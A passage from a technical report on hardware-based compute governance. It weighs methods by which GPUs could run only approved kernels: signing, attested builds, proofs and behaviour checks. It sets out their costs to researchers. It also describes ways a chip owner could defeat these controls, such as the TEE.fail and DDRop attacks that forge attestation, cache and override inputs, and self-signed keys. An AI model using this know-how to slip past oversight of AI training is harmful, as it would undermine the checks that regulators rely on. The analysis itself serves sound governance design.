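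Petrie and Aarne also point out that TEEs in general can provide evidence of what software ran, but do not stop a developer from using other software. One partial remedy would be to combine TEEs with licensing. A regulator would renew a GPU's licence only after receiving evidence that recent work had followed the rules. The GPU would not have to check each kernel, but an owner could break the rules until the current licence expired.

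GPU firmware is harder to replace than host software because Secure Boot requires the manufacturer's signature. Some devices also have rollback protection, which stops an owner from reinstalling an older version with a known flaw. NVIDIA reportedly puts 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors on each GPU. According to Petrie and Aarne, these power the GPU System Processor, which has access to everything on the chip and might be able to run an admission check.

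However, kernels may not currently pass through that processor. Gu and colleagues could not observe the whole process, but they think separate copy engines decrypt both kernels and data into the GPU's memory. If so, NVIDIA would have to change the design so that the GPU ran only code that the firmware had checked and locked against changes. Outsiders would also have to trust NVIDIA's proprietary firmware, and physical attacks can defeat Secure Boot on devices without suitable protection.

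A separate guarantee processor would be easier for outsiders to audit. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing its design and comparing it with scans of randomly selected chips. Another option is to use three processors from different manufacturers and act on the result that at least two of them produce, so that a government would not have to trust any one of them.

The guarantee processor still has to read the kernels. Confidential mode makes this harder because the driver encrypts kernels on the host, so a processor between the host and the GPU would need the session keys. A plug-in device could try to read kernels directly from the GPU's memory, but confidential mode currently blocks this. Even without that block, a sophisticated owner might be able to feed the device false readings.

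### Why the compiler does not fit beside the check

An admission check only has to hash a kernel and verify a signature, which can take a few thousand lines of code. Compiling a Triton kernel requires LLVM, which has millions of lines, as well as Triton itself, MLIR and the closed-source ptxas. Putting all this in the guarantee processor would defeat the purpose of keeping it small and open so that outsiders can audit it.

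Running the compiler on the processor that holds the signing keys would also create a security risk, because the compiler processes code that the owner supplies. A bug might let a carefully written program take control of that processor. Each compiler update would require another audit, whereas the signature check could stay the same for years.

It would be more practical to run the compiler in a TEE on the host, as in an attested build, and have the guarantee processor check the signed report. The processor's decision would then be only as reliable as that report.

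### What GPU attestation covers

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 facts that its verification software can report about a GPU. More than half concern certificates, signatures and reference files. The others include the GPU's model, the versions of its driver and start-up firmware, whether Secure Boot and debugging are on, and whether its measurements match NVIDIA's reference values. None of the 31 facts identifies a kernel, so the attestation covers only the GPU's firmware and configuration.

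The measurements labelled "driver" do not cover the host's driver either. In the NVIDIA forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reports that the GPU's attestation still passed after they modified the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system. A reply explains that the measurements cover firmware the driver loads onto the GPU, and that NVIDIA's attestation does not check the driver directly.

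The host's TEE therefore has to attest to the driver. The system in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* pairs the GPU's report with one from Intel TDX, a TEE that isolates a whole virtual machine. If TDX measured all the software in the virtual machine, an approver could confirm that the machine started with an unmodified driver and an approved compiler, but neither report would list the kernels that Triton compiled after startup.

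Software inside the TEE could add that information. Petrie and Aarne describe EQTY Lab's approach, in which hardware keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software loaded at the start. A session key then signs any code or data loaded later for training. If the logs were complete, an auditor could see which kernels the protected software had loaded.

Such a record is reliable only if it covers everything that could change the job. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of a system that uses TEEs to process private messages with AI. The auditors found several vulnerabilities, which Meta has fixed, and concluded that any unmeasured input to a TEE can become a vulnerability. For Triton, the inputs to measure would include the kernel cache and the `TRITON_KERNEL_OVERRIDE` setting, because either can replace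 the compiler's output.

### What physical access does to TEE evidence

The makers of trusted execution environments (TEEs) do not promise that their products will resist every physical attack. NVIDIA's threat model excludes attacks that open the GPU's package to tap the connections between the processor and its memory. Gu and colleagues explain that the GPU therefore leaves this memory unencrypted while the GPU is working. *PAL*M* (2026), which proposes using TEEs to prove facts about AI models, also excludes attacks that tap a server's memory connections or swap its GPUs.

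A cloud customer may reasonably accept these limits if a reputable company guards the data centre, but a regulator checking that company cannot rely on the company's own guards.

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. SecurityWeek reports that someone with physical access could use it to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD trusted execution environments (TEEs), including keys that sign attestation reports. The attacker could then defeat NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing and run AI work without any TEE protection. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix, because SEV-SNP, its TEE for virtual machines, is not meant to resist physical attacks.

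*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a second attack, which can produce false attestation reports on Intel TDX. The attack can also interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD's platform, but the researchers describe forged reports only for Intel. It requires control of the server's software, brief physical access and a device that costs less than $200 to build, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). A chip's owner normally has both the software control and the physical access.

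The owner of a governed chip could use a forged report to claim that an approved compiler had produced a cubin that the owner wrote by hand. A stolen attestation key could be even more useful, because the owner could sign false reports on another computer until someone discovered the theft and revoked the key. Comparing builds from Intel and AMD TEEs, as Hugenroth and colleagues suggest, offers less protection if the same owner has physical access to both machines.

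Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, before either attack, that TEEs were probably not secure against sophisticated actors with unrestricted physical access. They thought TEEs might be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company could struggle to hide a major effort to defeat them. That argument is weaker now that an attack needs only cheap equipment and brief access, although employees or inspectors might still discover the attack.

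Tamper-evident enclosures, inspections and independent sensors could add protection. If the admission check relied on reports from the host, the enclosure would have to cover the host's processor and memory as well as the GPU. Petrie and Aarne consider enclosures of various sizes, including some that surround a whole rack of servers. They note that four commercial cryptographic devices hold the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US security standard, and that nobody has publicly broken them. It is unclear whether these devices would withstand an attack by a state, and enclosures for AI chips would have to release much more heat.

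### Where each method would put the check, compiler and key

The table shows what each method needs if the owner might cheat. In every case, the chip also has to reject kernels that have not passed the check, or the system has to detect them afterwards.

| Method | Check | Compiler | Secret key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign finished kernels | GPU firmware or guarantee processor | Anywhere | With the approver |
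| Sign the IR | GPU firmware or guarantee processor, checking the compiler's output | In a TEE or outside the owner's control | One with the approver for the IR, another with the protected compiler for its output |
| Rebuild from approved source | GPU firmware or guarantee processor | With independent rebuilders | With the rebuilders |
| Use an attested build | GPU firmware or guarantee processor | In a TEE | In the TEE's hardware |
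| Validate behaviour at loading | On the chip or in a TEE | Anywhere | None for approving kernels |
| Monitor the whole job | Guarantee processor | Anywhere | In the guarantee processor, to sign its findings |

Signing finished kernels gives the owner the fewest opportunities to cheat. The approver's private key never has to enter the owner's building, and the chip needs only a public key that the owner cannot replace. Even an owner who controlled every compiler and cache on the host could not create a valid signature, and would have to attack the chip's check or the approver's security instead.

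Signing the IR and using attested builds are riskier because the owner's machine must contain something that the owner cannot control. One solution is for the owner to send StableHLO or Triton source to a server run by the approver, which would compile it and return a signed cubin. The owner would have no physical access to that server, but the approver might see the owner's code unless the server also used a TEE. Independent rebuilders would provide similar protection if the build were reproducible, and could also recheck a random sample of kernels from an owner's TEE.

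A mathematical proof of compilation would allow even an untrusted owner to run the compiler, but such proofs are still too slow to verify for each candidate during autotuning.

Checks on behaviour require a trusted observer, though not a trusted compiler. Honeycomb's validator relies on a TEE on the host, so a physical attack on the TEE could let an unchecked kernel run. A monitor that uses power readings needs sensors inside a protected enclosure. Petrie and Aarne recommend combining several independent measurements, so that an owner would have to falsify all of them.

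### Machine-owner keys in Linux

Linux users can already sign code that they compile on their own machines. A Linux module is a piece of software, often a driver, that runs inside the operating system. On many PCs with Secure Boot turned on, Linux loads a module only if it is signed with a trusted key. The organisation that distributes Linux signs the modules it supplies. But some other drivers have to be compiled on the user's machine to match its version of Linux, and the distributor's private key is not available there.

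Machine-owner keys solve this problem as follows:

1. The user creates a private and public key on the machine, requests trust for the public key and chooses a password.
2. The machine restarts. Before Linux starts, the user enters the password to confirm the request.
3. Linux then accepts modules signed with the new private key.
4. When Linux is updated, a tool such as DKMS can recompile the driver and sign it automatically.

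The confirmation in step 2 makes it harder for malware to add its own key, because malware normally cannot type at a screen that appears before Linux starts. The step does not restrict the machine's owner, who can type at that screen.

Triton could use a similar key to sign each cubin right after compiling it. Every autotuning candidate could run, and a researcher could edit a layer without asking for approval. The signatures could still help the owner keep out an intruder who had no access to the private key. But the owner could sign a kernel for a prohibited training run as easily as any other, so an outside approver would no longer control what the chip ran.

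An approver could regain some influence by certifying each owner's public key. A kernel's signature would then identify the owner who approved it. The approver could revoke the key of an owner who broke the rules, but someone would first have to discover the violation by other means.

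## What each proposal costs researchers

An admission check that a chip's owner cannot avoid also applies to every researcher who uses the chip. The check could make researchers wait longer after each change to their code, slow down their kernels, prevent them from running some experiments, or require them to show unpublished code to an outsider.

Petrie and Aarne guess how much extra cost AI developers would tolerate from governance hardware: 1–2% in typical circumstances, 5% if they needed it to satisfy regulations, and 20% with high-level backing. The guess appears in a footnote without supporting data, so it is only a rough guide. Petrie and Aarne also want the hardware to avoid significantly impeding development and debugging, a burden that a percentage of total cost can fail to reflect.

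A 5% limit on delay allows a 60-day training run to stop for three days, enough for three one-day reviews. A researcher who is testing ideas can tolerate much less delay. Suppose someone works eight hours a day and makes ten changes that each need new kernels. If the same percentages apply to working time, each change can be delayed by 29 to 58 seconds at 1–2%, 2.4 minutes at 5%, and 9.6 minutes at 20%.

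### How long researchers already wait

A cold compilation starts with no saved results, while a warm one reuses results saved earlier. According to PyTorch's *Reducing Compile Time* (2026), a cold compilation with `torch.compile` typically takes seconds to minutes for common models and can take tens of minutes to a few hours for very large ones. The table shows some measured times.

| Software and task | Cold | Warm |
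|---|---|---|
| vLLM 0.10, compiling various language models on an H100 | 11–21 seconds | 3–6 seconds |
| vLLM 0.20, complete start-up of Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3 seconds | About 47 seconds |
| Triton, attention benchmark | 10 seconds | 3 seconds |
| JAX, initialization and first prediction of AlphaFold2 on a TPU | 66.5 seconds | 20.7 seconds |
| JAX, first training step of Gemma 4 31B on TPUs | 3–8 minutes | – |

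*Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) is the source for the first row and tested vLLM with its compilation cache on and off. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the source for the second and timed each stage of start-up. Compilation took the longest, at 24.4 seconds, compared with 6.9 seconds for loading the model's weights. Reusing 34 MB of saved compiler output shortened start-up by 27.2 seconds.

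The Triton figures are from Red Hat's 2025 test. In the text, Red Hat reports that start-up was about 30% faster with a cache, but the chart shows 3 seconds with a cache and 10 without, a 70% reduction. The 30% figure may have come from the cached run taking 30% of the original time.

In *Using the Whole Slice*, Pazienza and El Bani (2026) measured AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They ran each case once, with a profiling tool on, so the exact difference is uncertain. The Gemma figure is from *Fine-Tuning and Serving Gemma 4 31B on Google Cloud TPU* (Kishnani, Goel and colleagues, 2026), which also reports that any change in an array's shape between training steps triggers another compilation.

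Checking signatures would hardly slow a warm start. At 300 MB a second, hashing Kim and colleagues' 34 MB of compiler output would take about a tenth of a second. Most of the added delay would come after a change, when the cache has no suitable kernel and the approver has to deal with a new one.

Such a delay can be long for the largest models. Meta engineers report on PyTorch's blog that some of the company's recommendation models took an hour or more to compile, and that they cut the time for one very large model from about 3,000 seconds to under 500 in a year. By default, PyTorch compiles on the GPU cluster itself, which keeps the GPUs from doing other work (ezyang, 2025, *State of torch.compile for training (August 2025)*).

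Kishnani and colleagues list a Google rental price of $11.06 an hour per H100. At that price, leaving 10,000 GPUs idle for ten minutes costs about $18,000, and a one-day wait for approval would cost about $2.7 million. A large company would probably pay less per GPU and could avoid much of the loss by giving the cluster other work during the wait.

Meta considers even small losses of this kind worth fixing. A later PyTorch post describes how the company measures the share of a job's total time spent training on new data. Meta introduced more than 40 techniques and raised this share above 90% by the end of 2025. If admission took another 5% of the total time, it would increase the time Meta still loses by at least half.

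### Compiling once for many machines

Some developers are already separating compilation from the jobs that use it, to avoid repeated compilation. PyTorch's developers are working on what ezyang calls precompile, which would produce a finished binary for a training script to load. They also want to compile a program once and send the result to every machine, instead of compiling it on each one. An approver could then sign the result before the job started.

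Sharing compiled files also reduces the number of approvals. vLLM's developers recommend generating the compilation cache once and copying it to other machines with the same environment. Meta shares its caches across all its training platforms, which cut the average compile time by about 40%. Kim and colleagues had the first server to start a model put its compiled files in memory that other servers could read. Together with some advance preparation, this reduced start-up time from 57–85 seconds to 11–21 seconds.

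Kim and colleagues also had two servers compile three models independently, starting with empty caches. Both servers produced the same set of files, identical except for a few bytes that recorded timings. This suggests that independent rebuilders could reproduce GPU kernels, although the test covered only three models and one set of software. They would have to remove or ignore the timing data before comparing hashes.

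### What compilation and tuning are worth

A chip could avoid most new approvals by running only the ready-made kernels in PyTorch's and NVIDIA's libraries, but researchers would lose `torch.compile`, which ezyang reports typically makes models 1.5 to 2 times as fast as eager mode. Without it, the same work would need 50–100% more GPU time, far above even the 20% limit.

In 2024, the paper that introduced PyTorch 2 reported that compilation gave average speed-ups over eager mode of 1.41 times for training and 2.27 times for inference on an A100 GPU. PyTorch's *Helion* (2025) gives figures for individual kernels on newer chips, also compared with eager mode.

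| Source of the kernel | NVIDIA B200 | AMD MI350X |
|---|---|---|
| Helion | 3.27 times as fast | 2.37 times |
| `torch.compile` with max-autotune | 2.7 times | 2.26 times |
| Hand-written Triton | 1.76 times | 1.65 times |

These are averages over a set of test kernels. A complete model usually gains less, because it also runs operations that the compiler cannot improve much.

Developers can sign finished kernels without losing any of this speed if they tune them fully first. Kernels end up slower when researchers cut the tuning search short to avoid waiting. According to a talk at DevConf.US (2026), a full random search in Helion often took 10 to 20 minutes, while a search that started from default settings finished in seconds but produced kernels 14–31% slower. If such kernels made up half of a job's running time, the job would take roughly 7–16% longer, which is over the 5% limit but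 within the 20% one.

Compiler settings can involve the same trade-off. Kishnani and colleagues used an option that skips some slow optimizations, which cuts compilation from about eight minutes to three but makes the model run about 2–5% slower. Their training run took 3.34 hours, so the five minutes saved were about 2.5% of the run. In a run of several weeks, the time saved on compilation would be negligible, and the slower kernels would clearly make the run longer overall.

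Approving many versions of a kernel can slow its launch, because the software has to choose among them. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025) reports that finding the right settings adds tens of microseconds to a launch, even when developers have tuned every case in advance. For short workloads, this delay can cancel out the benefit of the faster kernel. Programs that use CUDA Graphs can't look up settings at each launch, because the graphs replay a fixed recording.

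### Getting 200 candidates admitted

Suppose an autotuner compares 200 versions of one kernel, and the chip must admit each version before the autotuner can time it. PyTorch describes a recent search that combined suggestions from a language model with Helion's standard method, and tested an average of 186 candidates in 111 seconds per kernel. At that rate, a search of 200 would take about two minutes without an admission check, on a machine that can run 384 threads at once.

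The next table gives the delay that each of four kinds of admission would add. The five milliseconds for a signature and the one day for a review are assumptions. The 42 seconds is the average time the enclaves took to start in Hugenroth and colleagues' attested builds. The 79 seconds is the median time Ron and Monperrus needed to compile a small C program with a proof.

| Admission method | Time for each | 200 in turn | 200 as one batch |
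|---|---|---|---|
| Signature from a local key | 5 milliseconds | 1 second | 1 second |
| Attested build | 42 seconds to start an enclave | 2 hours 20 minutes | 42 seconds, in one enclave |
| Mathematical proof | 79 seconds | 4.4 hours | 79 seconds, on 200 machines |
| Human review | 1 working day | 200 working days | 1 day, if a reviewer can cover the whole list |

A local signature adds less than 1% to the search time, but an owner who holds the key can approve any kernel. An attested build protects the key better, and in a batch the enclave would add less than a minute. Hugenroth and colleagues' builds also took 14–62% longer than normal, which would add another 17 to 74 seconds if that increase applied to the full two minutes.

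The figure for proofs is optimistic, since Triton and ptxas are far more complex than the compiler in the experiment. Verifying the proofs would take another 2.8 hours, at about 50 seconds each. More machines would shorten the wait, but the owner would still have to pay for all the computation. Larger searches would need more proofs. *GPU Performance Portability needs Autotuning* (2025) mentions up to 1,000 configurations for an attention kernel at a single array size, and generating proofs for all of them would take about 22 hours on one machine.

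Batching also works only if somebody can list the candidates beforehand. That is often possible with TorchInductor's templates, but not with Helion's autotuner, which uses the timings from one round to choose the candidates for the next. In PyTorch's example, a language model suggested 15 configurations in its first reply. At 15 per round, 200 candidates would need 14 rounds, and a one-day review of each round would add 14 days to a two-minute search.

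The approver could instead approve the whole family of candidates. A reviewer would read the kernel's source once and accept a range of tile sizes and other settings. The autotuner could then test any combination in that range, over any number of rounds. The chip would still need evidence that each cubin came from the approved source, but an attested build could supply it with little added time. Human review would take one day per source change instead of one day per candidate.

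Developers could time the candidates on a separate, unrestricted chip, so that only the winner would need admission to the production chip. Even a mathematical proof would then add only about two minutes, including verification. The DevConf.US talk describes a method that would also reduce the number of candidates. Helion now starts its quick searches from the best settings it found for similar inputs on the same device, even if the kernel's source has since changed.

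### Apple's and Microsoft's approval systems

Apple and Microsoft already approve software from very many outside developers. Apple scans Mac software for malicious code in an automated process called notarization. Apple's developer documentation has stated that most software gets through within five minutes and 98% within 15 minutes.

A researcher who makes ten changes a day and waits five minutes for each would spend about 10% of the working day waiting, which is between the 5% and 20% limits. With 15-minute waits, that would rise to almost a third of the day. If an autotuner submitted 200 candidates one after another at five minutes each, it would wait almost 17 hours.

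Mac developers rarely face this problem because they can run their own builds on their own computers without notarization and submit only the version they want to distribute. The scan can also be quick because it looks for known kinds of harm. Deciding whether a kernel was meant for a prohibited training run would be much harder.

Microsoft requires its own signature on new drivers that run inside Windows. Developers can get it through a route that relies largely on their own assurances about the driver, or through one that requires them to run Microsoft's hardware tests and submit the results. With the second route, part of the delay comes before they submit anything. During development, they can put a PC into a test mode that accepts drivers signed with their own test certificates.

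Both companies therefore keep their approval process out of the daily cycle of editing and testing. They can do this because the checks mainly protect other people who install the software. But a governed chip with an unrestricted test mode would let its owner run anything, so governance would need to limit what owners could do in that mode.

### Which experiments need new kernels

Many experiments leave the kernels unchanged. *DeepCompile* (2025) describes a compiler for training across many GPUs that takes several minutes to prepare a large model. Researchers can reuse its results in later runs if key settings, such as the batch size and the length of the text sequences, stay the same. A researcher comparing ten learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the model, could use one set of approved kernels for all ten runs. Most experiments with different training data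 should also be able to reuse approved kernels.

The delays would mainly affect people who change the model's structure, number formats or kernels. Upgrading software could also require new approvals. JAX's *Persistent compilation cache* lists the parts of the key that identifies a saved program, including the computation, the version of JAX's compiled library, some compiler options, and the number and arrangement of the chips. If an approver signed saved JAX programs, a researcher who changed any of these would probably need a new signature.

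Strict signing would make some research tools hard to use, such as PyTorch's FlexAttention. Attention is how a language model relates each token to others. A researcher describes a new variant in a few lines of Python, and the compiler generates a fast kernel for it. Researchers have used FlexAttention, for example, to keep a model from mixing up separate documents that share one training sequence. ezyang counts 632 public projects that used FlexAttention in August 2025, up from 125 that January.

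If the chip accepted only a fixed list of kernels, researchers could still test many such variants in eager mode. The tests would be slower and might need more memory than the chip has, so some ideas would be practical only on small models. An AI agent that writes a kernel, times it and revises it could not work on such a chip.

If the approver signed an intermediate representation, researchers would still need approval for each new attention variant. If the approver signed the kernel generator instead, they could use FlexAttention freely, but they could not write machine code by hand or use a compiler that the approver had not yet reviewed.

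Slow compiler reviews would also affect speed. Kabakibo and colleagues compared nine major versions of vLLM released over about 18 months, or one every two months. Start-up times differed by more than a factor of four, and halved between versions 0.9 and 0.10. If each review took two months, researchers would always be about one version behind. The Meta team's improvements show how much a longer delay might matter, since a lab using a year-old compiler could have waited about six times as long for the same model to compile.

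Checks on behaviour leave researchers the most freedom, although a validator or a restricted framework would still reject some harmless programs. Passive monitoring would allow those programs too, but a false alarm could interrupt an unusual experiment.

### What the approver would see

An approver who signs finished kernels receives machine code, from which a skilled engineer can recover much of the algorithm. If the approver signs StableHLO or a PyTorch graph, the file directly lists the model's operations and the sizes of its arrays, which a company may consider more sensitive than any one kernel. Independent rebuilders need the source code, and each one is another organisation that could leak it.

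Attested builds can reveal much less. In Imamura's proposed system, the source code, build settings and finished binary stay private. The verifier receives only their hashes and a signed report, and the binary goes straight to the machines that will run it.

Hashes still reveal a little information, because a verifier who suspects that a company is using a particular public kernel can hash that kernel's source and look for a match. An approver who also has to judge the source would need to read it or rely on a private audit like Imamura's.

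Petrie and Aarne suggest ways to limit disclosure when auditors rely on logs. The logs could stay in the developer's building, like a flight recorder in an aircraft, unless an incident required an investigation. Or regulators could receive them after a fixed delay, when the methods they described were no longer cutting-edge. Neither option would require researchers to wait for permission, but manual audits might take skilled engineers a lot of time, especially if each company designed its models differently.

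The percentage limits do not account for the disclosure of code and model designs. A company might accept a 5% increase in spending but refuse to show an unreleased model design to a foreign government. A university group that publishes all its code might rather disclose everything than pay to run an enclave.

### Free compilation on small clusters

One compromise would require signed kernels only for large runs. On small clusters, researchers could edit, autotune, use AI agents and compile whatever they like without approval. This would resemble the test modes that software companies offer, with a limit on the amount of computation. Once a design was ready for a large run, researchers would submit its finished kernels for review. A one-day review would add only 1.7% to the length of a 60-day run.

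The limit has to apply to the chips' combined work, because an owner could divide a large run among many small clusters. Petrie and Aarne discuss a similar problem for limits on total computation. They suggest that delaying data from outside a cluster by even a few seconds might make it much harder to combine several clusters into one run, since the chips in a training run exchange data constantly.

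An owner could also run the parts one after another, saving the partly trained model in between. To counter this, Petrie and Aarne propose making a cluster wait months before it can use unexplained data. In their example, each run stops at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and the delay is three months, so reaching 10<sup>27</sup> would take ten restarts and at least 30 months. The same rule could also keep researchers from using a legitimate dataset until an auditor had confirmed its origin.

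Small clusters can also do harmful work, because running a finished model or adapting it to a new task takes far less computation than training it from scratch. This compromise therefore suits a rule about large training runs much better than a rule about every use of AI.

Approved generators could further reduce the burden of large runs. A company would run an approved version of TorchInductor in a protected environment on the large cluster, and would need a review only to use a different compiler. The approver could admit kernels from any other source immediately, log them and audit them later. That would keep the cluster working, but a prohibited run might finish before the audit began.

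### When the research itself needs a large cluster

A two-tier rule depends on researchers finishing their experiments before the large run starts. Frontier developers could object that some of the most important questions arise only at scale. A new number format may work in a small model but become unstable in a large one. Software problems can also depend on the number of machines. ezyang explains that if one machine in a training job recompiles while the others do not, or its compiler makes a different choice, communication among the GPUs can time out. Engineers may then need to change kernels mid-run while thousands of GPUs sit idle.

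Most kernels run on a single GPU and handle only its share of the model, so developers who know what that share will be can compile and tune a kernel for the same array sizes on a few identical chips. They can also prepare versions for several number formats and batch sizes, and have the approver accept them as a family. Giving every machine the same signed kernels would also prevent the mismatches between compilers that ezyang describes.

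This answer is weaker for kernels that exchange data among thousands of GPUs, because their speed depends on the whole network. It also does not help with unexpected faults. For those cases, an approver could offer an urgent review, or admit the repaired kernel immediately and examine it within a few days. The time lost would then depend on how often such changes occurred. Three one-day halts would take up 5% of a 60-day run, which is the limit, and twelve would take up 20%.

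A company that repeats an established training method could probably stay within 5%. One that uses its largest cluster to invent new methods could exceed 20% under strict signing, so it would have more reason to prefer approved generators or later audits.

### The four answers and their costs

| Answer | Waiting | Running speed | Experiments ruled out | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign finished kernels | A review for every new kernel or batch | No loss if developers tune fully beforehand; 14–31% slower kernels with Helion's quick search | Any that create new kernels on the governed chip | Machine code |
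| Sign the intermediate representation and trust the compiler | A review when the program or the compiler changes | Little loss, unless reviews delay better compilers | New model designs, unless the approver signs the generator; unapproved compilers | The model's graph or the kernel's source |
| Prove where the binary came from | At least one extra compilation for rebuilding; about 42 seconds plus slower compilation for an attested build; minutes or hours for proofs | Little loss | Any whose source the approver has not accepted | Source code for rebuilders; hashes for attested builds, plus whatever a review of the source requires |
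| Check behaviour | Milliseconds per kernel for a validator; none for passive monitoring, except after a false alarm | From 11% less to 27% more running time in Honeycomb's tests; little loss for passive monitoring | Programs that the validator or framework cannot handle | Little if the checks stay on site; logs or recorded results if auditors need them |
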